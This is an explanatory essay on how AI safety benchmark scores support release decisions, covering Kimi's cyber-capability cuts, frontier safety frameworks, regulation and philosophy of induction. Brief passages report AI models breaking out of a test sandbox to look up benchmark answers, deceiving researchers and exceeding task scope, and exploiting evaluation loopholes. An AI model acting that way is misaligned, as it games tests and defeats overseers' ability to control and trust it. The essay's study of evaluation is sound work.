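# Why safety and deployment decisions require inferences beyond benchmark tasks

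## What does a safety evaluation measure, and how can its result be read?

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI model could cause serious harm or help a person cause it. AI companies run these tests on their own models before release, and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) run them too. The results inform decisions about whether to release a model, who may use it and under what restrictions. Some developers set a capability threshold in advance, a level of ability at which they will add safeguards or hold the model back.

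Evaluators almost never observe the harm itself, such as a biological attack made easier by a chatbot. They measure proxies instead. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives the examples of whether a model can supply relevant information and whether it shortens the planning of a hypothetical attack. Any conclusion about the real danger therefore requires an inference from tested cases to untested ones. Psychologists have argued since the 1950s about when such an inference is sound, and AI researchers have borrowed much of their vocabulary.

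### Items, scores and constructs

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, which means outsiders can download, run and modify it. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (Baptista, 2026) reports that, to limit misuse, Moonshot removed cyber-related data from the model's training data and from its reinforcement-learning environments (practice settings in which success earns the model a reward), but kept general coding skills. Moonshot then compared the released model with a similar one trained without these cuts. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the released model solved 81% of the problems on the company's in-house hacking test, while the uncut version solved 90.5%.

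An item is one problem on a test, together with a rule for marking it. On Moonshot's test, each item is a recently disclosed flaw in real software, such as the Linux kernel, with the usual defences switched on. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the model receives the source code, a short hint and the compiled program. It succeeds if it achieves arbitrary code execution, which means making the target run any instructions the attacker chooses. The task is the kind of work the items have in common, here writing a working exploit for a known flaw, though news reports often call each item a task. A benchmark is a fixed set of items with a scoring rule, so that different models face the same test, and the score is the resulting number. Moonshot's score is the share of items solved within three attempts.

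Similar scores can reflect different levels of success when tests use different scoring rules. Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K3, scored 33.3% on the same in-house test, gaining full control of the target in a third of the items. It scored 32% on the exploit test used in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by the British institute and its American counterpart. But K3 reached arbitrary code execution on none of that test's 41 items, which involved flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Its 32% must have come from partial progress.

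A construct is a property, such as intelligence or skill at hacking, that nobody can observe directly and that a test is meant to measure through its items. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) illustrates how a task relates to a construct with GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school maths problems. The task is to give short answers to word problems, and an answer scores if it exactly matches the correct one. The construct, which the paper calls the phenomenon, is multi-step mathematical reasoning, and it has to be inferred from the answers.

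### Capability and propensity

Moonshot's test measures capability, or what the model can do when someone asks it to solve the problem. Evaluators also test propensity, or what a model tends to do when it has more than one option. They put the model in such a situation and count how often it takes each option.

Kimi K3 provides examples of both. Its exploit scores measure capability. The agencies also found, as TechInformed reports, that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploit development or offensive operations during the evaluation. This is a finding about propensity, because a more guarded model might have refused. In August 2026, K3 also broke out of a test sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) to look up a benchmark's answers online, as Constantin recounts. The escape required capability, but using it this way during a test showed a propensity that a capability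 score would not have predicted.

The difference between a model that refuses to write exploits and one that is unable to matters in practice for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads the files can modify them. A determined user may be able to remove a tendency to refuse. Moonshot's cuts targeted capability, and an inability to write exploits should be harder to undo, though further training might undo it too.

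### Three readings of one drop

An official deciding whether Kimi K3.1 Pro is acceptable as a public download could interpret the drop in score from 90.5% to 81% in at least three ways.

The most cautious reading, the task-level one, is that the released version solved fewer of these items than the comparison version did, with this hint and in these three attempts. It doesn't cover any other items, even new ones that Moonshot might have written. It is very unlikely to be wrong unless the items were marked incorrectly.

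The construct-level reading is that the released version is less skilled at hacking. Both news headlines reflect this reading ("cut its hacking skills", "curbs hacking ability"), and Moonshot told Reuters that the comparison showed a reduction in offensive cyber performance. This reading may well be correct, but it could be false even if the task-level reading is true, because hacking requires skills that the test leaves out. An attacker targeting a company usually has no hint about where the flaw is, often has no source code, and after getting in has to move through the network without setting off alarms. The cuts could have reduced the model's performance on kernel exploits without affecting these other skills.

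The drop could also be partly luck. The four scores that Constantin lists for this test are 90.5%, 81%, 33.3% for K3 and 85.7% for V4.1-Flash, an open model from the rival company DeepSeek. If each score is simply the percentage of items solved, all four fit a test of 21 items, with 19, 17, 7 and 18 solved. On a test that small, the drop from 90.5% to 81% is two items, and a rerun could plausibly erase it. The scores would fit a test of 42 or 63 items equally well, and the drop would then be four or six items.

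The official wants to know whether the model will help attackers less. Inferring that from these scores requires everything the construct-level reading requires and more, including a choice of what to compare the model with. No attacker ever had the version that scored 90.5%, because Moonshot didn't release it. The new model solves well over twice as many items as K3, which attackers could already download, and slightly fewer than V4.1-Flash. Maier points out that 81% on real exploit problems is high for a model that anyone will be able to run, and that the cuts did not bring the ability down to a low level. Moonshot's own defence uses a different comparison. It aims not to push the frontier of cyber capability with open weights, and it places the model behind closed models that have been public for at least three months.

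CSET distinguishes a model's capability from its usefulness to someone with bad intentions. A slightly weaker model that is free and that its maker cannot withdraw might help attackers more than a stronger one behind a monitored service. A strong model might add little for people who already have good tools. Researchers measure usefulness with uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without the AI system, but Moonshot's test had no human participants.

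### Validity belongs to the interpretation

Validity is whether a test supports the conclusion that someone draws from it. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) is the classic argument against the everyday use of the word, which treats validity as a quality of the test itself. A committee of the American Psychological Association had set out to specify what researchers should investigate before anyone publishes a psychological test, and had found that it needed to distinguish four types of validity. Three of them involve checking the test against a later outcome, a present outcome, or an agreed body of content. The fourth, construct validity, applies when no outcome or body of content fully defines the property being measured. The researcher then needs a theory of how the property shows itself, and has to check the theory's predictions along with the test.

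Cronbach and Meehl concluded that researchers can validate only a principle for making inferences from a test, not the test itself, and that the same test may support some inferences and not others. Whether Moonshot's test is valid therefore depends on the inference. The Kimi scores support the task-level reading almost completely, the construct-level reading to some extent, and the claim about attackers rather weakly.

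The psychologist Samuel Messick, who developed the view further, writes in *Validity of Test Interpretation and Use* (1990) that validity is a matter of degree and that new findings can raise or lower it over time. If outside groups found the same gap between the two Kimi versions on several other hacking tests, the construct-level reading would become more valid without any change to Moonshot's test. Messick also counts the use of scores as a basis for action among the key issues of validity, so the concept applies to decisions such as the official's.

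Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, carry this over to machine learning and give it a compact form:

M ∧ A → I

M is the measurement, A is a set of assumptions and I is the inference; the formula states that M and A together imply I. A benchmark score at best measures performance on one dataset and one problem, they argue, so whatever else a conclusion contains has to come in through A. In the Kimi case M stays the same throughout and A gets longer with each reading. The assumptions are where the argument needs evidence, and where a critic should look. (The educational measurement theorist Michael Kane worked out how to break such an argument into separate steps.)

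A rival account treats validity as a feature of the instrument, so that a test is valid if, for example, the property it is meant to measure causes the scores. Freiesleben and Zezulka regard the two accounts as complementary, since the rival account concerns what has to be true for a test to measure something and the other concerns how anyone could know that it does. That seems right, and for someone who has to make a decision using a score, the pressing problem is how to know whether the test measures the property.

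### Sound experiments, wider claims

This can happen even with a good test. Batalis (2026) makes the point in *What Did We Actually Measure?* with an example from laboratory practice. A Western blot is a standard technique for measuring how much of a particular protein a sample contains. If treated cells contain less of the protein than untreated cells, the treatment may have suppressed its production, or the cells may be making as much as ever and breaking it down faster. The blot can measure the amount correctly, but that measurement alone doesn't establish that the treatment suppressed production.

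Batalis, a biochemist, treats AI safety evaluations as experiments. In her biology example, a model has to find errors deliberately added to published laboratory protocols. A good result is not direct evidence that the model can help a user troubleshoot a failed experiment, though she allows that the two abilities may overlap. They could differ because the evaluation guarantees that the text contains an error, and the evaluators have the correct version. An experiment may have failed even though the protocol was correct, for example because of a spoiled reagent or a contaminated sample, and the model has only the information the user thought to mention.

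The format of a test item can create a similar gap. Batalis asks readers to name the capital of Laos from memory, and then to pick it from London, Paris, Rome and Vientiane. Both questions test geography, but many people who fail the open question will get the multiple-choice one right.

Her remedy is more experiments, chosen to separate the possible explanations. For Kimi, that would mean testing both versions on other kinds of hacking, to see whether the drop shows up there too, and on ordinary programming. If the released version had declined as much at ordinary programming, the cuts would have made it somewhat worse at programming in general, and "less skilled at hacking" would be a misleading description.

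### How often benchmark makers do this work

The largest review so far suggests that too few language model benchmarks are shown to measure what they are meant to measure. Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences, three on machine learning (2018 to 2024) and three on language processing (2020 to 2024). A keyword search for benchmarks of language models left 2,189 articles, and an AI model narrowed these to 522. Then 29 expert reviewers read those and kept 445, each of which introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. The reviewers answered a fixed list of questions about how each benchmark defined its construct, chose its items, scored the answers and justified its claims.

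Most of the articles (78.2%) defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions (47.8%) concerned something with no agreed definition, such as "harmlessness". Only 16.0% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results, so in most of them a reader can't tell whether a difference between models is real or due to chance, as a difference of two items out of 21 might be. Just over half (53.4%) offered some evidence that the benchmark measures its construct.

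The choice of items was also a weakness. Bean and colleagues describe a benchmark's items as a sample from a much larger set of possible items, but 39.3% of the benchmarks relied at least partly on whatever items were easy to get. Their example is AIME, a mathematics exam taken without a calculator. Its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a model's score on them does not predict how it will do with larger numbers, which are hard for language models.

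These percentages are approximate. Two people independently reviewed 46 articles, and their agreement was moderate, at 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also covers only conference papers, not companies' in-house tests, including Moonshot's, which could be better or worse.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ranked 53 models on each of 56 benchmarks to check whether the benchmarks' labels matched the results. Benchmarks that measure the same construct should rank the models in roughly the same order, and should agree less with benchmarks that measure something else. But safety benchmarks with the same label often produced rankings that were only weakly related. Some of them may be poor tests, or their makers may have used the same name for different things. Either way, a good score on one is weak evidence of a good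 score on another. Capability benchmarks were not clearly distinct from each other. Rankings on reasoning benchmarks, for instance, often agreed with rankings on knowledge benchmarks about as well as with each other. A high score on a reasoning benchmark may therefore be a fair guide to results on other capability benchmarks, even if "reasoning" is the wrong name for whatever they have in common.

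Models' rankings by accuracy on BBQ, a set of questions about social bias, followed their rankings on reasoning benchmarks more closely than their rankings on other bias benchmarks. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that developers publish with a new commercial model, so a buyer who reads it as a measure of bias may be looking at a second reasoning score.

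## What does a release decision need to know?

The official in the Kimi example wanted to know whether a model would help attackers. Large AI developers have written similar questions into their release rules, in documents called frontier safety frameworks. In these, a company describes the dangers it will test for and what it will do if a model poses them. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), a research review with advisers from more than 30 countries and international bodies. Most of these commitments are voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some of them into law.

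### What the thresholds describe

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has a threshold for chemical and biological weapons of known types. A model crosses it if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain such a weapon and use it, with serious potential for catastrophic damage. Anthropic's example of a basic background is an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. The definition doesn't include a test score. To apply it directly, Anthropic would have to know what thousands of strangers with such degrees could do with the model.

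A separate threshold covers new kinds of weapon. A model meets it if a well-resourced team could use the model to design and deploy such a weapon without recruiting one of the few people, perhaps hundreds worldwide, who have the expertise. Anthropic specifies in footnotes that the team has millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes, that the weapon could do at least as much harm as COVID-19, and that the baseline for comparison is a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

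OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company was still applying to new models in September 2026, has two levels, High and Critical. In biology and chemistry, a model counts as High if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known threats. "Counterfactual" assistance is help beyond what the novices would have had anyway, and OpenAI sets that baseline at unlimited access to the tools of 2021. Novices today can use many AI models that didn't exist in 2021, so a new model could count as High even if it adds little to what people can already get elsewhere.

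Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model reaches one of these levels if it gives people with low to medium resources enough help with weapons of mass destruction to increase expected harm on a severe scale. This definition also depends on what people would do with the model and how much damage would follow.

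Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is even further from anything a benchmark measures. One way a model could meet it is if AI progress runs at twice the expected rate and automated research plausibly explains much of the increase. Anthropic would judge this by what it observes or expects, so it might learn that a model had crossed the threshold only after the model had been doing research for some time.

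### How test scores enter the decision

OpenAI has the more explicit procedure for using test scores to judge whether a model has reached a capability threshold. It runs automated tests, which it describes as proxies, on every model that the framework covers. Its biology tests cover five stages of making a weapon, from the initial idea to release, and include questions on troubleshooting laboratory work. Each automated test has an "indicative threshold", a score that OpenAI chose in advance as a sign that the model may have reached the capability threshold. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, which can decide whether the model has crossed the capability threshold or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or a test by outside experts. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

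A score above the threshold prompts a closer look, and the committee then relies on what OpenAI calls "holistic judgment" about all the evidence. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) describes deployment decisions for AI agents as depending on a benchmark score that looks deceptively clean. At OpenAI, at least according to its stated process, the score is one of several inputs.

Anthropic has largely given up on naming the tests in advance. It says in its policy that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show whether a model has passed a threshold, so it asks instead for a strong argument that the risk is low. It publishes its own arguments in periodic reports. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, claims that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that severe and pervasive undetected misalignment is very unlikely.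 (A misaligned model is one that pursues aims its developer did not intend.) Test results can support such claims, but the claims go beyond any list of results.

The drawback of this flexibility is that a company judging its own argument has a commercial interest in finding it convincing, whereas anyone can check whether a model scored above 80%. Anthropic concedes that developers may differ widely on what counts as good risk assessment, and it would prefer third parties to decide which arguments are adequate. A fixed passing mark would make decisions more predictable, but choosing the mark would still require judgment, because the only good reason to choose 80% over 60% is a belief about how dangerous models with those scores are.

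### What the law asks

Regulation in California, New York and the EU built on the company frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI. These rules also concern real-world effects.

The EU's AI Act places duties on the makers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a company can show that it complies by following a Code of Practice published in July 2025. The code's safety and security chapter requires signatories to run evaluations that have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. An evaluation has internal validity if its result is sound within the test, which it would not be if, say, the answers had leaked into the model's training data. It has external validity if the result is a good guide to the model's behaviour outside the test environment. Signatories therefore have to justify an inference from tested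 cases to untested ones, which can be called an extension.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they assess whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. Its definition covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, but neither law specifies a test or a passing score.

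In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices line up with the California act and the EU code. Its definition of systemic risk includes any "foreseeable and material" risk that the company's most advanced models will lead to severe harm, whether OpenAI is still building them or customers are already using them. By including foreseeable risks, OpenAI commits itself to considering events that have not yet happened in testing or anywhere else.

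### Ruling in and ruling out

Ruling a capability in means concluding that a model has it, and ruling it out means concluding that the model lacks it. Tests can be inconclusive, as they were for the models in several of the best-known release decisions.

Ruling out a capability is usually harder than confirming one. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show what it can do, by prompting it well, giving it tools or training it further. OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model may do in real use, since people keep finding better techniques. When a model fails a task, the testers may not have found the right approach. Success shows that the model can do at least that task, but not necessarily related ones. A model that finds errors planted in a laboratory protocol, as in Batalis's example, may still be unable to rescue a failed experiment.

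OpenAI's framework is in some tension with itself here. If a model stays below the indicative thresholds on the automated tests, the Safety Advisory Group may conclude that it lacks High capability and recommend no further action. That is a ruling-out based on proxies, by a company that regards its own elicitation as a lower bound. The procedure could still be sound if OpenAI sets the indicative thresholds low enough, so that a model sets off the alarm well before it becomes dangerous. (How failed tests can support an argument that a model is incapable, and how large a safety margin such an argument needs, are large subjects in themselves.)

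When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not established that the model had crossed its threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. But it could not clearly rule this out, as it had done for every earlier model, and so it applied its stricter safeguards, known as ASL-3. These include tighter security against theft of the model and classifiers, which are separate programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers. Anthropic released the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 on the same day under ordinary safeguards because it could rule out the threshold for that model.

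The decision followed from the burden of proof set by Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The version in force that month allowed ordinary safeguards only for a model whose capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, so uncertainty about whether a model was close to a threshold was a reason for more protection.

OpenAI reasoned similarly in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and operate a computer for its user. It had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, the threshold for a High classification. But it treated the system as High as a precaution and activated the corresponding safeguards. Bengio and colleagues report that multiple developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices.

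In these cases, each company had to show only that its tests left open a serious possibility that its model was dangerous. Even that required an inference from questions and exercises that were safe to run to what novices might do with real pathogens.

Precaution also has drawbacks. Classifiers that block dangerous biology will sometimes block legitimate work, which is presumably why Anthropic offers trusted users exemptions. And if developers can no longer rule out a threshold for any new model, the threshold stops separating the models that need extra care from those that don't. Anthropic was close to this point with its threshold for automated AI research in February 2026. It determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but wrote on its policy page that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments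 than it would like (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic didn't want to rely on those assessments alone. When it launched Opus 4.5, it had committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and it published the one for Opus 4.6 that February.

### From "cannot rule out" to "meets"

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it was still developing. A model can reach that level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human intervention. OpenAI based its announcement on several days of preliminary evaluations and on expert assessments. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including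 in training and testing.

By 1 September OpenAI had run more evaluations, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) stated that GPT-6 Astra met the Critical threshold, the first OpenAI model to do so. OpenAI released the model two days later. Its *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as the most capable model the company had broadly deployed, with significantly stronger protections against harmful cyber actions.

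The firmer conclusion seems to have changed surprisingly little. OpenAI had already tightened security in August, when the capability was only a possibility, and it did not withhold the model after concluding that the capability was present. The question shifted from what the model could do to whether the protections would hold. Answering that also requires an inference beyond the tests, because attackers will try things that the testers did not.

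Evaluators may also find it easier to confirm that a model has a capability in cybersecurity than in biology. They can let the model search for flaws in real software inside a sealed environment, and a working exploit is close to the event of concern. In biology, the equivalent test would be to have a novice make the weapon, which nobody can responsibly do.

### A decision about propensity

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model*). The decision followed tests of alignment, which is whether a model acts as its developer intends. The model had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and acted beyond the scope of its tasks, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026), which relies on a report in the *Wall Street Journal*.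 OpenAI had planned to launch it in October, and observers expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human assistance.

The tests showed that the model had a propensity to deceive people and exceed its permissions, at least in testing. To decide against release, OpenAI also had to judge that the model would deceive customers or exceed its permissions in their work, often or seriously enough to outweigh the benefits of release. Customers would have given it different tasks and supervised it less. The prediction is plausible, since a model that deceives its testers gives no reason to expect better behavior elsewhere, but the number of incidents in testing doesn't establish how often they would happen in ordinary use.

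Releasing a well-behaved model would have required the reverse inference. OpenAI's framework lists claims a developer might defend to show that a model will not cause severe harm on its own. One is that the model consistently applies human values "in novel settings", with "sufficiently minimal indications" of misbehaviour such as deception. Novel settings are, almost by definition, ones the tests did not include. The word "sufficiently" leaves the acceptable amount of misbehaviour to judgment, so an outsider cannot tell from the framework how far GPT-6.1 Astra fell short.

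OpenAI has made the same kind of inference about models that it has not finished training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold in August while it gathered evidence of alignment from smaller runs. That evidence is useful only if the large run will produce a model that behaves like the models from the smaller runs. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on the day it confirmed the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, proposes that developers document the safety of such runs before continuing them, ideally in a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

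Anthropic went further on 30 November, when it paused the general release of all new advanced models. According to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, the pause is meant to ensure that safety and security measures keep up with development. A decision about a whole class of future models can't be based on the test results of any one of them.

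### The evaluation gap

Performance on pre-release tests does not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the real world, a problem that Bengio and colleagues call the "evaluation gap." They also find that reliable testing has become harder because models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. As a result, a dangerous capability could go undetected.

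Part of the gap is a lack of relevant questions. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) compared 194,955 questions from widely used benchmarks with the capabilities and tendencies that the EU's Code of Practice lists as sources of serious risk. According to Caban's summary, 61.6% of the coverage relevant to the regulation concerned the tendency to hallucinate, or make up facts, and another 31.2% concerned how reliably a model performs. All the other categories together accounted for the remaining 7.2%.

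Three of the thirteen capabilities on the list had no questions in the collection: evading human oversight, self-replication or self-improvement, and AI research and development. Seven more had only a token number. Autonomy, for example, had five, and a model's ability to reason about itself had eleven.

The original study looked at a small set of benchmarks, most of whose makers had never set out to test for loss of control, so it doesn't support Caban's broader claim that the missing capabilities have no coverage "across the entire public benchmark corpus". Developers and government institutes run other tests, some of them unpublished, that do address these capabilities. OpenAI's framework, for example, calls for measuring each covered model's ability to speed up AI research. The mapping matters more for people outside the companies, such as a regulator or a business customer who has only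 a model's scores on the familiar public benchmarks. If the model did well on all the benchmarks in the study, that person would know a good deal about how often it makes things up but have no direct evidence about whether it would try to evade oversight.

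## Can a strictly task-level reading inform the decision?

A regulator who has only a model's benchmark scores could play safe by claiming nothing beyond them. But this strictly task-level reading leaves the regulator with nothing to decide by. The argument for that conclusion runs as follows:

1. Whether a developer should release a model depends on the harms and benefits that would follow, compared with those of holding it back.
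2. Those harms and benefits would come from what users, attackers and the model itself do after release, and these cases are not among the items on the test.
3. A strictly task-level reading covers only the items on the test, under the conditions of the test.
4. Facts about the tested items do not, by themselves, make any claim about untested cases true or even more probable.
5. So a task-level reading bears on the decision only if someone adds a premise that links the tested cases to the untested ones.

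Extending a benchmark result beyond the tasks tested requires an added premise. That premise can be modest ("the next hundred problems will be like these hundred") or ambitious ("the model has little skill in virology").

Premise 2 has a small exception, since a customer might ask a question that was on the test. Even then the model may answer differently the second time, and very little of the possible harm would come from such repeats. Premise 4 looks more doubtful because in easy cases people supply the added premise without noticing. When a model has failed 80 problems out of 100, they conclude that it will probably fail the next one, which assumes that the next problem is like the others.

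### Green, grue and a test score

The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the classic demonstration that observations alone don't determine how to generalize from them. In *The New Riddle of Induction*, he starts from a point he credits to David Hume, that predictions can't be logically inferred from past events, and asks why past cases seem to support some predictions well and not others.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* sets out Goodman's example. Suppose that every emerald examined before a certain time *t* is green. Goodman invents the word "grue" for anything that either has been examined before *t* and is green, or has not been examined before *t* and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is then grue as well as green. The evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but they lead to different predictions about the first emerald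 examined after *t*. There are infinitely many possible words like "grue", each with its own prediction.

Nobody expects to find a blue emerald. Goodman explains this by saying that "green" is better entrenched, meaning that people have used it, or words that pick out the same things, in many more past predictions. Whether or not he is right, his explanation relies on something outside the sample of emeralds.

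Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, applies the riddle to AI benchmarks. Suppose a model does well on legal questions that come with the relevant text attached. Its success could be an instance of general legal reasoning, of answering questions about a supplied legal text, or of recognising patterns in questions from familiar sources. All three descriptions fit every item on the test, but they lead to different predictions about how the model would do if a lawyer asked for a memo that requires finding and comparing current authorities. Adding more items of the same kind may not help, because all three descriptions could fit those too.

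Entrenchment is a weaker guide here than it is for emeralds, because "legal reasoning" has a long record as a description of people but a much shorter one as a description of language models. A person who can answer hard questions about a statute can usually learn to look one up.

The same problem arises when a low score looks reassuring. A model might find only 20 of the errors in a test of the kind Batalis describes, in which each of 100 laboratory protocols contains a planted error. Perhaps the model can't help a novice whose experiment has failed. But perhaps it does badly only at finding errors in a text, and would do much better if a user described what had gone wrong in the laboratory. Or perhaps the testers' prompt was poor. All three hypotheses fit the score, but only the first would be reassuring.

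Goodman also holds that a case confirms a hypothesis only if it lends the hypothesis some credibility that carries over to other cases. He imagines someone joining three unrelated statements, about a number, the moon and the coronation of Elizabeth I, into one. Proving one part gives no reason to believe the rest. A strict task-level reader has to treat the items on a test the same way, as a hundred separate facts.

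### What the decision needs from the test

Suppose the developer of the model that found 20 errors must choose whether to release it. Releasing a model that can help novices make a weapon does 1,000 units of harm, in whatever unit the developer uses. Withholding a model that cannot help them does 10 units of harm through lost benefits. The right choice does no harm in either case.

| | The model is capable | The model is not capable |
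|---|---|---|
| Release | 1,000 | 0 |
| Withhold | 0 | 10 |

Let *p* be the probability that the model is capable. The expected cost of release is 1,000*p* and the expected cost of withholding is 10(1 − *p*). Withholding is cheaper when

1,000*p* > 10(1 − *p*), which means *p* > 10/1,010 ≈ 1%.

The costs are invented, and changing them changes the cut-off. If wrongly withholding the model cost 100 units, the cut-off would be about 9%. But whatever the costs, the developer needs a value for *p*, the probability of something that nobody tested. The score of 20 out of 100 can't be used as that value because it is only a share of protocols.

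To get from the score to *p*, the developer needs two more things. One is a prior, the probability that the model is capable before anyone has seen the result. The other is an estimate of how often capable and incapable models would score this low. Say the prior is 10%, and 90% of incapable models would score this low. If only 5% of capable models would do so, Bayes' theorem gives

*p* = (0.10 × 0.05) / (0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.90) ≈ 0.6%

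and the developer should release the model. If 20% of capable models would score this low, perhaps because testers often fail to draw out what a model can do, then *p* is about 2.4% and the developer should withhold it.

So the same score and costs lead to opposite decisions, depending on whether the figure is 5% or 20%. That figure is a claim about how performance on the test relates to ability outside it, which a strict task-level reader declines to make. Without it, the developer is left with the prior of 10% whatever the score was, so the test does not inform the decision.

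### Who decides how much evidence is enough

An older argument applies to the 1% cut-off. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Rudner (1953) argues that evidence never completely verifies a scientific hypothesis. A scientist who accepts one must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. Rudner would want a high degree of confidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, but much less that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. He also wonders how probable the Manhattan Project scientists required it to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they ever consciously considered the question in those terms.

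One objection is that scientists can report how probable a hypothesis is and let others decide whether that is enough. An AI evaluator might likewise report the scores and let the company's leaders draw the conclusions. Rudner replies that reporting a probability of *p* already means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is *p*. That doesn't quite follow, because a scientist can offer an estimate without treating it as settled. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele agrees with critics that Rudner's original argument fails, but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers.

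*Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas, 2000) gives a better answer to the objection. Douglas argues that scientists risk error at many stages before they report a result, and that people who use the result never see most of the choices involved. Her main example is a 1978 study in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave rats dioxin, a toxic pollutant, and counted liver tumours. Pathologists later re-examined the slides, once for the US Environmental Protection Agency and once at the request of the paper industry, and the counts changed each time. In the last round, seven pathologists could not readily agree, so they settled the classifications by majority vote. A pathologist who classes every borderline growth as harmless will make dioxin look safer than one who classes them all as cancerous. Pathologists have to choose how to classify these growths, and Douglas thinks a responsible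 choice takes into account what would happen if it were wrong.

Graders of AI tests face borderline cases too, such as an answer that gets a dangerous procedure mostly right. Kimi K3's 32% on the Chrome exploit test depended on a decision to give partial credit. Even the task-level reading contains a few such judgments, and a regulator who uses the score relies on them.

If an evaluator declines to infer anything, the company will still release the model or withhold it, following whatever rule applies when nobody has shown anything either way. Under the policy Anthropic had in May 2025, declining to infer meant stricter safeguards, whereas under California's SB 53 it leaves the developer free to go ahead. The evaluator has in effect chosen one of these outcomes without comparing their consequences. Rudner complained that scientists who ignore their value judgments still make them, "intuitively,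 unconsciously, haphazardly".

### The case for reading results narrowly

There are good reasons to be suspicious of broad readings of benchmark scores. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji and colleagues (2021) object that AI researchers treat a few influential benchmarks as milestones towards general-purpose AI, even though these benchmarks consist of particular tasks and datasets. They would rather see benchmarks used for concrete tasks with a clear scope and context.

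Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a guide for policymakers by Olawale Salaudeen and three colleagues, similarly criticizes companies for testing models on narrow tasks, such as multiple-choice science questions, and then announcing "reasoning" or "understanding". One of its examples is GPQA, a respected science benchmark that people often cite to support inflated claims about reasoning. Salaudeen and colleagues warn that decisions about regulation, funding and deployment already rest on questionable interpretations like these. They suggest asking exactly what someone is claiming, what the test covered, and whether the evidence connects the test to the claim.

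Benchmark makers define their constructs loosely, and safety benchmarks with the same label agree only weakly. A reader may well conclude that the safest policy is to make claims only about performance on the tasks. Narrow claims are easier to check and harder to use in marketing.

But neither work recommends stopping at a task-level reading. Raji and colleagues want evaluation to tell people how systems behave in the real world, which means in cases outside the test. The Stanford HAI guide distinguishes a criterion, which evaluators can measure directly, from a construct, which they can't. Its example of a criterion is accuracy at arithmetic, which it says might support the claim that "model A can be used as a calculator." That claim is modest and avoids any talk of intelligence, but it still goes beyond the test results, because people use calculators for sums that nobody has checked yet.

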